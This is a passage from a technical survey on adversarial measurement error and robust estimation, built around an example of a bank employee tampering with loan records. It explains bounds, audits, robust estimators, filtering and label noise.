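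An adversary who sees the repayments can also reduce the slope to zero. The lower end of the range reaches zero when $t\,\text{sd}(Y) = b$, that is, when $t$ equals the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. In the loan example this correlation is 0.89, so the employee would need an average squared error of 0.8. Many real relationships are much weaker, and with a correlation of 0.3, an average squared error of 0.09 would be enough. Classical error of that size multiplies the slope by $1/1.09$, a loss of about 8%, whereas the adversary removes all of it. The adversary does this by subtracting from each person's income the part that repayment predicts, which leaves recorded income uncorrelated with repayment. A slightly larger error can make the slope negative. An adversary who never sees the outcome can do neither, because $b/(1+t)$ always stays above half of $b$.

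Both formulas fail when $t$ reaches 1, the standard deviation of income. The employee can then record nearly the same income for everyone, and the slope has no upper limit. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) proves a general version for models with several inputs. The damage becomes unlimited once the budget reaches the smallest singular value of the table of inputs, which measures how widely the records spread in the direction where they spread least. Correlated inputs reduce the budget needed. If the bank also uses age, with a correlation of 0.5 with income, an employee who may alter both columns needs a total average squared change of 0.5 instead of 1. That is enough to make the two columns identical after scaling, so that no regression can separate their effects.

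Li and colleagues also tested a different kind of attack, in which the adversary could add one record of limited size. They used 536 records of stock returns and a regression that used seven international indexes to predict the Istanbul exchange. The best possible adversarial record changed the target coefficient much more than any of 10,000 random records of the same size. In another test, they brought one coefficient to zero and left the others almost unchanged, which would make the tampering hard to notice from the coefficients alone. The added record itself might be easier to spot. Its size in the first test was 0.2, which would mean moves of about 7% on every exchange in one day if spread evenly over the eight returns.

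### Working back from the recorded data

The bank doesn't know the true slope and sees only the file that the employee has altered, so its problem runs the other way. Let $C$ be the covariance of recorded income and repayment, and $V$ the variance of recorded income. The true income is $X = W - U$, which differs from $W$ by an error of at most the same size. The same algebra, with the roles of $X$ and $W$ exchanged, puts the true slope between

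$$\frac{C - t\,\text{sd}(Y)}{V - t^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C + t\,\text{sd}(Y)}{V - t^2},$$

provided that $V$ is larger than $t^2$. If it isn't, the data set no limit on the slope.

The file with ordinary typing errors had $C = 2$, $V = 1.25$ and $\text{Var}(Y) = 5$. A bank with these figures that knew only that the average squared error was at most 0.25 could not rule out any slope from 0.88 to 3.12. For example, true incomes of $0.418W + 0.093Y$ would meet this limit and give a slope of 3.12.

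The classical correction is $C/(V - t^2) = 2$, the midpoint of this interval. Assuming that the errors are random removes an uncertainty of 1.12 in each direction, but we cannot check that assumption from the file. More records would determine $C$ and $V$ more precisely but would not narrow the interval. Similarly, Chao and Dobriban argue that for shifted data in general, the true quantity is often unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would leave several values possible, so the error need not vanish as the sample grows.

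*Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) treats nearly the same problem, with an accurate outcome, a budget on the squared error in the input, and errors that may depend on both the outcome and the true input. It computes the exact set of possible slopes from the whole joint distribution of the recorded data and known limits on the values. These limits can shrink the set. For example, if nobody earns less than zero, the bank can discard any explanation that requires negative true incomes.

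### The classical corrections against an adversary

The two attacks that produced 4.16 and 1.18 can be run against each standard correction. These corrections all recover the true slope of 2 when the error is classical and their other conditions hold.

| What the bank does | Result when the file gives 4.16 | Result when the file gives 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by the old reliability ratio of 0.8 | 5.20 | 1.47 |
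| Subtracts the error variance of 0.25 from $V$ | 89 | 1.40 |
| Calibrates on files that the employee knew it would check | 4.16 | 1.18 |
| Calibrates on files chosen secretly at random | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| Uses replicates that share the manipulation | 4.16 | 1.18 |
| Uses the employer's figure as an instrument | 3.95 | 1.72 |
| Fits the line to true incomes from secretly chosen files | 2.00 | 2.00 |

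Dividing by 0.8 makes the inflated slope worse because the correction can only raise a slope. SIMEX also moves it in the wrong direction, since it extrapolates from smaller slopes to larger ones. The figure of 89 arises because the employee has reduced the variance of the recorded incomes to 0.262, so subtracting 0.25 leaves only 0.012 to divide by. A careful analyst would distrust a correction that multiplies the slope by twenty, but would see nothing unusual in the downward attack's corrected slopes of 1.47 and 1.40.

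To make this correction work again, the bank needs evidence of how the error covaries with income and repayment, not just its variance. That evidence normally comes from a validation sample, but an employee who knows which files the bank will check can leave those incomes correct. The calibration line then has a slope of 1, and the bank concludes that no correction is necessary.

Replicate readings fail in a similar way. If the employee alters the paper form before two clerks type it, both clerks enter the same false income, and the apparent reliability ratio is 1. If the employee can alter only one of the two readings, the bank may see a sign of tampering. Under the upward attack, the covariance of the readings is 0.506 and the variance of the altered one is 0.262, so the apparent reliability ratio is 1.93. Classical error cannot produce a ratio above 1. But the downward attack gives 0.74,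 which looks like the result of ordinary typing errors. The dependable remedy is to take both readings from sources outside the employee's control and leave out the altered file.

An instrument the employee cannot alter is not enough either. Even if the employee never sees the employer's figure, the employee's errors depend on true income, so the instrument correlates with them too. An employee who does see the figure can choose errors that target it directly. In the earlier example, its covariance with true income was 0.5. If its variance is 1 and the employee subtracts 0.4 times its deviation from its average from every income, the covariance between the instrument and recorded income drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the estimated slope rises from 2 to 10. This uses only 0.16 of the 0.25 budget. With the whole budget, the employee can bring the covariance to zero, and the slope cannot be estimated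 because the bank would have to divide by zero. Again, the bank needs a second untouched source of income data so that it can use one as the instrument for the other.

*Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) describes how to build instruments from variables the analyst already has. The method requires the average error to be unrelated to the other variables, a condition that an adversary need not meet. According to the paper, its assumptions about the error cannot be tested without additional data.

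The comparison of two branches also fails if the employee works at one of them, even when the errors at both branches have the same variance. Suppose that variance is 0.25, and the employee works at the branch where incomes vary more and uses the errors there to pull incomes towards the average. The difference in covariance becomes 2.27 and the difference in variance 0.27, which gives a slope of about 8.5.

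### Secret random audits

After the employee has finished, the bank can defeat them by picking, say, 500 files at random and asking those applicants for payslips. It has to keep the selection secret only until nobody can alter the records, because after that the employee can't treat the chosen files differently from the rest.

Regression calibration doesn't fully work even when the calibration files are chosen secretly. It gives 2.15 and 1.60 for the two attacks, as the table shows. The method requires non-differential error, and an employee who looks at $e$ violates this requirement. If the employee had seen only the incomes, calibration on a secret sample would have returned exactly 2.

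However, the bank knows both the true income and the repayment for the 500 audited files, so it can fit the line to those records alone. The slope is then right on average whatever the employee did to the recorded incomes, because the fit does not use them. Its standard error is about 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.91 to 2.09, compared with a range of 0.88 to 3.12 from the altered file and a limit on the budget. In this example, the fit is also at least as precise as regression calibration under classical error with the same 500 payslips, which has a standard error of about 0.047 because the bank must estimate the calibration line too.

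The approach works only if applicants cannot forge the payslips, the applicants who respond are typical of those the bank asks, and the employee has not also altered the repayments. If the repayments are in doubt, the audit has to check them against bank statements.

The bank can also use an audit to estimate the size of the budget, by averaging the squared errors it finds. This estimate is less reliable when the employee concentrates the changes in a few files. If all the tampering is in 20 of 10,000 files, a random audit of 500 misses all of them about 36% of the time, and the bank would conclude that there was no tampering. The line fitted to the audited true incomes would still be correct.

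### Bounds in the statistical literature

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The term became common only in the early 2000s, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but work on such ranges for regression slopes is much older. *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* (Erickson, 1993) traces this work to Corrado Gini in 1921. Gini's interval runs from the least-squares slope to the slope from the reverse regression, in which the analyst predicts income from repayment and then rearranges the equation to give repayment in terms of income. For the file with typing errors, these slopes are 1.6 and $5/2 = 2.5$, the same limits as earlier, when the bank had no outside information.

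Gini's interval does not require a budget, but it assumes that the error is uncorrelated with both the true income and $e$. Under the upward attack, the interval runs from 4.16 to 4.59 and excludes the true slope of 2.

*Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Leamer, 1984) extends the bound to several mismeasured inputs. The analyst regresses each variable on all the others, then solves each fitted equation for the original outcome. If each coefficient has the same sign in all of these equations, the true coefficients lie within the region that the regressions span. Otherwise the possible values are unbounded.

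The loan example with age falls into the unbounded case. Regressing repayment on recorded income and age gives coefficients of 1.5 for income and 0.25 for age. Regressing income on repayment and age, then solving for repayment, gives 2.67 and −0.33. Doing the same with age as the outcome gives −2 and 9. The income coefficient changes sign, so an analyst who suspects error in both income and age can't be sure that higher income goes with higher repayment. This happens even though Klepper and Leamer assume that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true inputs. They address the problem with prior information about how serious the errors are, which plays the same role as a budget.

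Later authors relaxed the assumptions about correlation. Leamer (1987), in *Errors in Variables in Linear Systems*, allowed the measurement errors in a system of equations to be correlated with each other, and Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek (1985), in *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors*, studied correlated errors in any subset of the variables. Erickson explains that no bounds exist if the measurement error can correlate freely with $e$, so the analyst has to supply some other limit. He credits Bekker and his co-authors with finite bounds derived from an upper limit on the variances and covariances of the errors, which is the early result closest to a budget.

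Erickson proposes limiting the correlation between $U$ and $e$, which can arise without an adversary. In a study of earnings and education, for instance, able people may earn more and learn more in fewer years, so years of schooling understate their education. The error and the unexplained part of earnings are then negatively correlated, and Gini's interval still holds.

A positive correlation between the errors widens the interval. In the loan example, recorded income and repayment have a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst is sure that the correlation between the errors is at most 0.5, the slope lies between 1.53 and 2.62. As this limit approaches 0.8, the interval grows to between 1 and 4. If the correlation may equal 0.8, any slope is possible. Erickson still assumes that the error is uncorrelated with true income, so his intervals do not apply if an employee pulls recorded incomes towards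 the average.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, place a limit on the share of wrong records instead of the size of the errors. In what they call contaminated sampling, whether a record is wrong does not depend on its true value. In corrupted sampling, the case that matters for an adversary, it may depend on the true value in any way.

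Horowitz and Manski's example uses US household incomes in 1989. Up to 12.1% of the incomes in the official survey were wholly or partly estimated by the Census Bureau, because some households did not take part and others left questions unanswered. Horowitz and Manski consider only errors in these estimates and set aside households that misstate their incomes. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. Under contaminated sampling, the share among all households lies between 44.8% and 58.6%. Under corrupted sampling, it lies between 39.4% and 63.6%, which is 12.1 percentage points either side of the published figure. The median income lies between about $25,500 and $33,000 under contaminated sampling, and between about $22,000 and $37,300 under corrupted sampling.

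Horowitz and Manski also contrast two approaches to worst cases. Traditional robust statistics holds the truth fixed and measures how far errors could move the estimate, as in the range from 1.18 to 4.16. Identification analysis holds the recorded data fixed and finds which truths could have produced them, as in the range from 0.88 to 3.12. The second approach is the relevant one for an analyst who already has the data, because the data rule out some possibilities that seemed open beforehand. In the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), they point out that the population mean can be bounded under contaminated sampling, which the traditional approach cannot do.

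### Whether such bounds are too wide to use

Erickson reports that researchers rarely use even Gini's interval, because it is too wide to be useful for many typical data sets. When the correlation between the input and the outcome is 0.1 and both have a variance of 1, Gini's interval runs from 0.1 to 10. Bounds that allow for an adversary can be much wider. For the file that produced 4.16, the formula for the true slope gives an interval from −2.2 to 179, which contains 2 but is too wide to base a lending policy on.

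Many practical questions don't require a precise slope, though. If the bank only wants to know whether higher income goes with higher repayment, it can find the budget at which the lower limit on the slope reaches zero. For the file with $C = 2$ and $V = 1.25$, that budget is a typical error of about 890, so the answer holds under any smaller tampering. If the bank needs the slope to be above 1, the answer holds up to a typical error of about 410. Erickson suggests reporting bounds this way, as a function of the limit on the errors, so that readers can apply their own view of how bad the errors might be.

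A wide interval is also informative about the data. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) discusses studies that follow the same units over time, where either measurement error or unmeasured differences between the units could explain why two standard estimates disagree. It argues that a wide range means the data cannot separate the two explanations, and that a single coefficient would give false precision. The bank that reports 2 because it assumes random errors is also giving false precision.

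Extra information can make the bounds much narrower. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Stapleton, 1987) shows how restrictions on the coefficients, such as one coefficient being zero, reduce the set of possible values. If the limit on the errors is small enough, a wrong restriction leaves no possible values, so the analyst can test it. *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations* (2018) tightens the bounds by analysing companies' investment, saving and debt together, since all three outcomes depend on the same mismeasured input. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) uses two measurements of the same quantity and allows each to have a slightly curved relationship to it. When the true value is normally distributed and the limit on the curvature is 0.2, its formula gives an interval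 of about 1% on either side of the central estimate.

These narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions, which an adversary may be able to violate. *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations* assumes classical error. A limit on curvature allows for a badly calibrated instrument, but not for an employee who edits both measurements after reading the repayments.

The bank must still choose the budget, and it can only guess unless it carries out an audit. Horowitz and Manski reject the argument that a point estimate is preferable because it requires no such choice. Without a limit on the errors, the analyst can't say how far off the point estimate is, or even whether its bias is finite.

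## Many small changes and a few large ones in training data

The employee in the loan example could alter every file, as long as the average squared change stayed within a fixed limit. Another employee might be able to alter only 100 of the 10,000 files but write anything in them. An estimator that works well despite one employee's changes may fail under the other's. The ordinary average is the best possible estimator when every record may change a little, but changing a single record without limit can make it arbitrarily inaccurate.

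### Two kinds of budget

Statisticians often express a limit on many small changes as a limit on a Wasserstein distance. To compute the distance, they match true values with recorded values to make the changes as small as possible. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average size of these changes. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of their average square, which is the typical size $t$ from the previous section. A limit on the share of changed records corresponds to a limit on the total variation distance, the smallest possible probability that a true value differs from its recorded value.

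Chao and Dobriban give the example of hospitals that photograph tissue samples to look for cancer. Different equipment alters every image slightly without producing outliers (values far from all the others), so a Wasserstein budget describes the differences better.

Lai and Bayraktar cover both kinds of budget with one formula. If $U_i$ is the change to record $i$, the adversary must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|U_i|^p \le t^p.$$

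With $p = 2$, this limits the average squared change. As $p$ approaches zero, $|U_i|^p$ approaches 1 for every changed record, however large the change, so the left-hand side becomes the share of changed records.

An attack can be small under one budget and large under the other. Adding a million to 100 of the 10,000 incomes changes only 1% of the records but produces an error with a typical size of 100,000.

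### Why the average is best against many small changes

Suppose the bank wants to know the average income of the population its applicants come from. With $n$ records, $d$ quantities to estimate and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each quantity, Chao and Dobriban calculate the minimax risk exactly. It is

$$t^2 + \frac{d\sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(t + \sigma\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2$$

for an adversary who must shift every record by the same amount and for one who may coordinate the changes after seeing the whole sample, respectively.

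For income alone, measured in thousands, let $\sigma = 1$, $t = 0.1$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The constant shift gives 0.0101 and the coordinated attack 0.0121. Independent errors of the same size with mean zero give $(1 + 0.01)/10{,}000$, or about 0.0001. The square roots of these values give the typical error in the bank's figure for average income, which is about 100 for the constant shift, 110 for the coordinated attack and 10 for independent errors. With a million records, random error would throw the figure off by only about 1, but the coordinated attack would still throw it off by 101.

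The coordinated attack amplifies the sampling error. If the applicants' true incomes average 10 more than the population's, the adversary adds 100 to each, and if they average 5 less, it subtracts 50 from each. Over many samples the typical change is 100, and the final error is always eleven times the sampling error.

Another estimator can't do much better than the average. If the recorded incomes average 3,000, the true incomes could average 2,900, with 100 added to each, or 3,100, with 100 subtracted from each. Both cases produce the same file, so any estimate is off by at least 100 in one of them. Changes with a typical size of 100 can't move the average by more than 100, so its worst-case error exceeds this minimum by at most its ordinary sampling error. The full proof shows that no estimator has a smaller worst-case risk, whatever the budget.

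This result applies when the analyst does not know the shape of the distribution, or knows that it is normal. Suppose instead that the values are spread evenly over an interval of width 1 with an unknown centre. Without tampering, the midpoint between the smallest and largest of 10,000 values is typically off by 0.00007, compared with 0.003 for the average. But the midpoint depends on just two records, and an adversary can concentrate the budget on them. Chao and Dobriban's guarantee for the average is better than the midpoint's once the typical change exceeds about 0.00003.

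They prove a similar result for regression when the inputs are correct and the adversary alters only the outcomes. For prediction, least squares has the smallest possible worst-case squared error, $(t + \sigma\sqrt{d/n})^2$, where $d$ is now the number of coefficients and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome. The worst attack pushes each outcome further in the direction the fitted line was already wrong. For estimating the coefficients, they prove only that the squared error of least squares is within a factor of four of the best possible.

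In the loan example, random errors in repayment left the slope at 2. An adversary allowed to change a typical repayment by 10 can add 10 for every 1,000 of income above the average and subtract 10 for every 1,000 below it. This raises the slope to 2.1, no matter how many files the bank has.

### A few changes without limit

Under Huber contamination, each record comes from the true distribution with probability $1-\eta$ and from any other distribution with probability $\eta$. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversary sets 1% of them to 1,000. The ten false values add 10,000 to the total, which moves the average to about 10. The median moves by about 0.013 if the adversary replaced ten values at random, and by about 0.025 if all ten came from the lower half. Both shifts are smaller than the median's sampling error of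 0.04.

More data does not protect the average from an adversary who changes a fixed share of the values. Setting 1% of them to 1,000 moves an average near 0 to about 10, whether there are 1,000 records or a million. If a fault instead replaces 1% of the values with either 1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability, the average is typically off by 3.2 with 1,000 records but by only 0.1 with a million. The errors increasingly cancel, but only because their signs are random. A fault that always wrote 1,000 would shift the average as much as the adversary does.

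The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of records that an adversary must replace to move the estimate any distance. For the average this share is effectively zero, since one record is enough. For a trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom 10% of values and averages the rest, it is about 10%, and for the median it is 50%. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, credit Hampel with formalising the idea in 1971 and Bickel and colleagues with identifying one half as the natural limit in 1982. The limit is one half because, if half the recorded incomes cluster around 3,000 and half around 5,000, the analyst can't tell which half is false.

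The influence function describes what happens well below the breakdown point. It gives the effect of a small share of records at the value $x$, per unit of that share:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\eta \to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\eta)F + \eta\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\eta}.$$

Here $T(F)$ is the estimate from the clean distribution $F$, and $\delta_x$ stands for records that all have the value $x$. The influence on the average is the distance from $x$ to the mean, which has no upper limit. The influence on the median of a standard normal distribution is never more than 1.25 in either direction. Multiplying 1.25 by a share of 1% gives 0.0125, close to the shift of 0.013 in the example. Statisticians call the largest absolute value of the influence function the gross-error sensitivity.

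The Huber estimator is a compromise between the average and the median. It is the value $m$ at which the deviations $X_i - m$ add up to zero after those above $b$ are set to $b$ and those below $-b$ are set to $-b$. A very large $b$ gives the average, and a very small one approaches the median. With the common choice of $b = 1.345$ for standard normal data, the gross-error sensitivity is 1.64.

### The trade-off between outliers and small changes

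The median does badly when every value may move a little. Suppose an adversary can change a large set of standard normal values by a root-mean-square amount of 0.1. The adversary raises every value between 0 and 0.42, about 16% of the data, to 0.42. The average squared change is 0.01, which is the most allowed. Half of the values are now at least 0.42, so the median has moved from 0 to 0.42, about four times as far as the adversary could move the average.

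| Estimator | Shift when 1% of values become 1,000 | Largest shift when all values may move (typical change 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean (10% from each end) | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Huber estimator ($b = 1.345$) | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0.013 | 0.42 |

Lai and Bayraktar found this trade-off using the adversarial influence function from the previous section (the largest shift per unit of change). They prove that this function is at least 1 for a broad class of estimators of a distribution's centre, including Huber's, and that it equals 1 for the average. For the Huber estimator, it is $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ under a budget on squared changes, where $\beta$ is the share of values within $b$ of the estimate. This share is 82% in the table, which gives 1.10.

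They also derive the estimator with the smallest adversarial influence for a given limit on gross-error sensitivity. It treats values near the centre much as the average does and gives values in the tails no additional influence. In their example, the data follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and gross-error sensitivity is limited to 3. Values more than 4.8 above the distribution's minimum then have no additional influence, and the adversarial influence is only about 1.01. An estimator can therefore protect against outliers while losing very little protection against small changes, unless it is as extreme as the median.

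The adversarial influence function applies only to vanishingly small changes, as Lai and Bayraktar acknowledge, and can be a poor guide to larger ones. For the median of 10,001 values it is about 100, because an adversary can put all of the allowed change into the single middle value. But once that value passes its neighbours it is no longer the median, and at a typical change of 0.1 the ratio is 4.2. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation* (2019), Bayraktar and Lai extend the analysis to several parameters, including regression coefficients, and find the same trade-off when an analyst estimates the centre and the spread together.

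Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, report a similar contrast for a method that trains one neural network to generate imitation data and another to distinguish it from real data. They prove that, for several problems, their version's error shrinks at the best possible rate under a Wasserstein-1 budget. Earlier researchers had found that a related version was not optimal for estimating a distribution's centre under Huber contamination. The two versions also differ in their details, so the contrast may not be due to the budget alone.

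### Regression with extreme inputs

In regression, the Huber loss replaces the squared gap between a point and the line. For a gap $r$ it is $r^2/2$ up to the cutoff $b$, and $b|r| - b^2/2$ beyond it, so a large gap counts in proportion to its size instead of its square. The fitted slope $s$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,\psi(Y_i - sX_i) = 0,$$

where $\psi$ cuts gaps down to $b$ as before.

Huber regression works well against false outcomes. Suppose one of the bank's 1,000 files records a repayment 100,000 above average for an applicant who earns 1,000 above average. That file raises the least-squares slope from 2 to about 3, while the Huber slope is about 2.002.

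However, the formula limits the gap but not $X_i$, which multiplies it. Suppose the false entry is instead an income a million above average, next to an average repayment. At the correct slope, this one record contributes $1{,}000 \times 1.345$ to the sum, more than the other 999 records together can offset. The slope has to fall to about 0.001, where the line passes close to the false point. Least squares gives 0.002, so the Huber loss offers no protection here.

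Another weakness is that a large gap never stops counting. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, study the Welsch loss,

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(1 - e^{-\tau r^2/2}\Big),$$

which levels off, so that a point very far from the line has almost no effect on the slope. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly this happens. In simulations with 5,000 data sets at each level of contamination, they found that large outliers biased the Huber estimator more than the Welsch estimator. They also prove that when the noise has thin tails, the Welsch estimator's error is of order $\sqrt{d/n} + o/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $o$ is the number of altered outcomes. This is the best possible rate, even against an adversary who knows all the data.

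A levelling loss is hard to minimize because it can have several local minima, where any small change in slope worsens the fit even though a better slope exists elsewhere. Hammouda and colleagues show that a search succeeds if it starts close enough to the truth, and that the Huber estimate is normally close enough. But they prove this only for well-behaved inputs and an adversary who alters only outcomes. With the false income of a million and $\tau = 1$, a search that starts from the Huber slope of 0.001 never reaches 2, because the false point holds it in a local minimum near zero.

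When income is the only input, the bank can look for impossible values before fitting the line, but a false record with hundreds of inputs may look normal in every column.

### Why many quantities are harder

Suppose an analyst has a million records of 400 quantities each, all independent and standard normal, and an adversary replaces 1% of the records with ones in which every quantity equals 1. Each false value is one standard deviation above the mean, which is not unusual. Each false record is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ from the centre, which is also the typical distance for a genuine record, whose 400 deviations are positive or negative at random.

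The false records move the average by 0.01 in each quantity, or 0.2 in total distance. Taking the median of each quantity separately is worse, because each median moves by 0.013 and the total is $20 \times 0.013 \approx 0.25$. The same false records can shift all 400 medians at once, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of quantities, $d$. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) notes that methods of this kind lose a factor of order $d$ in squared error. Some versions of the trimmed mean for many quantities avoid this loss, but their running time grows exponentially with $d$ (Pittas and Pensia, 2024, *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*).

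### Filtering

The false records all lie in the same direction from the centre. Along that direction, genuine records have a variance of about 1, but the full data have a variance of 4.95. Filtering, a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses such excess variance to find outliers. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) describes the general idea as removing records to shrink the largest variances. A typical version has four steps.

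1. Compute the average of the remaining records and their covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would produce, stop and report the average.
4. Otherwise, give each record a score equal to its squared distance from the average along that direction. Delete records at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and return to step 1.

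In the example, the false records are 1% of the data but account for 79% of the total score, so about four in five of the first deletions remove false records. Deleting a few genuine records does little harm, because it barely changes the average of the rest.

Step 3 works because outliers cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. If a share $\eta$ of outliers moves the average by a distance $\delta$, they must lie about $\delta/\eta$ from the centre on average, which adds roughly $\delta^2/\eta$ to the variance in that direction. A shift of 0.2 with 1% of outliers adds about 4, as in the example. If the same 1% of outliers adds no more than 0.1 to the variance in any direction, they can move the average by at most about $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.03$.

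The formal guarantee uses a condition called stability. A set of genuine records is stable if removing any share of up to $\eta$ leaves an average within $\delta$ of the true mean and a variance in every direction within $\delta^2/\eta$ of 1. According to Pittas and Pensia, filtering and several related algorithms then estimate the mean to within a constant multiple of $\delta$, and their running time grows polynomially with the size of the data.

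The size of $\delta$ depends on how often genuine records take extreme values. For data with tails as thin as the normal distribution's, contamination adds an error of order $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$, or about 0.02 when 1% of records are outliers. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, this error is of order $\sqrt{\eta}$, or 0.1, because an outlier is then harder to distinguish from a rare genuine value. Neither error grows with the number of quantities. Ordinary sampling error adds roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.02 in the example. These figures ignore constant factors.

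The analyst needs to know roughly how much the clean data vary, because step 3 uses that variation as its standard of comparison. The analyst also needs an upper limit on the share of outliers. A bank that has never seen clean files may not know either of these.

### Both budgets at once

Real data can contain a few false records and small errors in all the others. Nietert and colleagues let an adversary replace a share $\eta$ of the records and move the rest by an average distance of up to $\rho$. For clean data with variances of at most 1, their filtering algorithm has an error of order

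$$\sqrt{k\eta} + \rho$$

plus a sampling term, where $k$ is the number of directions the analyst cares about at once. For the average, $k = 1$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the two terms are 0.1 each. To recover the whole distribution of 400 quantities, $k = 400$ and the first term rises to 2.

It was not obvious that filtering would still work against many small changes combined with a few large ones, because a limit on the average change still allows some records to move far. Moving one record in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 is an average change of only 0.1, but it can add 100 to the variance. Nietert and colleagues suspected that no fast algorithm could achieve the smaller error theoretically possible for thin-tailed data.

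A few months later, Pittas and Pensia proved that the existing algorithms already do so, once the analyst changes one setting to allow for $\rho$. Roughly, this works because few records can move far when the average movement is small. If $\rho = 0.1$, at most 1% of records can move by more than 10, and the algorithm can treat these as additional outliers. The remaining records still contain a large stable set. For thin-tailed data, the error is of order 0.02 + 0.1 instead of 0.1 + 0.1, not counting sampling error.

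The result also covers a stronger adversary, whose average change must stay within $\rho$ in each direction separately rather than in total distance. For example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 400 quantities moves every record by a distance of about 2, but the average change in any one direction is only 0.08. The earlier guarantee would allow an error of order 2 here, while the newer one allows 0.08.

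### Contamination near one half, and unequal sources

Most guarantees require the share of false records to stay clearly below one half. Peng and Neykov work out what happens as it approaches that limit, for normally distributed data and an adversary who sees everything. The minimax squared error is of the order of the larger of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n(1-2\eta)} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\eta^2\log\frac{e}{1-2\eta},$$

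where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The term on the left is ordinary sampling error with $n(1-2\eta)$ records instead of $n$. The adversary can use each false record to offset a genuine one, so that neither gives any information. With 4,900 false records out of 10,000, the analyst is no better off than with 200 clean ones.

The term on the right is the error that more data can't remove, and it grows slowly with the fraction of false records. With $\sigma = 1$, it is about 0.01 when 10% of the records are false, 0.4 at 40% and 1.2 at 49%, again ignoring constants. The median shows why it stays moderate. If an adversary replaces the lowest 49% of the values with enormous ones, the median becomes the 99th percentile of the original values, which for normal data is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. In data with heavier tails, the 99th percentile would be much farther from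 the mean.

Prior knowledge can reduce the sampling term. If the analyst knows that at most 5 of 400 averages differ from zero, but not which ones, the $d$ in the formula falls from 400 to about 27.

These results treat all records as equally suspect, but a bank may trust some branches more than others. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that record $i$ is false with a known probability $\lambda_i$, which can differ between records. For values within a distance $r$ of zero, the minimax squared error is of order

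$$r^2 \min_{c}\left(\frac{1}{N(c)} + c^2\right),$$

where $N(c)$ is the number of records whose probability of being false is at most $c$. An estimator that simply discards all the records above the best cutoff $c$ achieves this.

Suppose one branch supplies 1,000 files with a 1% rate of false records and another supplies 100,000 files with a 10% rate. Using only the cleaner branch gives $0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011$, and using both gives about 0.01, so the bank should discard the second branch's files, which are 99% of its data. If the second branch's rate were 2%, using everything would give about 0.0004, and the bank should keep all the files. The bank needs to know the rates only up to a constant factor. For many normally distributed quantities, the proven upper and lower limits differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, so discarding may not be the best strategy.

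The adversary in this work may choose the false values after seeing the data, but the records that become false are selected at random. That assumption fails if an employee can target the supposedly clean branch.

When false records outnumber genuine ones everywhere, no estimator can find the true average from the data alone. At best, an algorithm can return a short list of candidates, one of which is close to the true average. But Chaudhuri and colleagues describe earlier research showing that a small set of trusted records, such as the bank's audited files, can make estimation possible even when most of the other data are false.

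## Wrong labels, from random flips to chosen ones

The labels so far have been amounts, such as first-year repayment, but many labels are categories, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. With two categories, every wrong label is the opposite of the right one, so an adversary gains influence by choosing which labels to flip, not by making individual errors larger.

### Five kinds of label noise

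Researchers in computational learning theory, who study how much data and computing time an algorithm needs to learn a rule, call wrong labels "noise". They classify noise by who picks the affected records and who decides what happens to them.

Under random classification noise, every label has the same probability, below one half, of being flipped. A clerk who ticks the wrong box in 10% of files, whatever the applicant's circumstances, produces this kind of noise.

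Under Massart noise, the probability of a flip can differ between applicants, up to a limit $\eta$. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, describe this as an adversary controlling a random share $\eta$ of the records and deciding which of those labels to flip. Their example is an agency that distributes labelling work at random among people, some of whom are untrustworthy.

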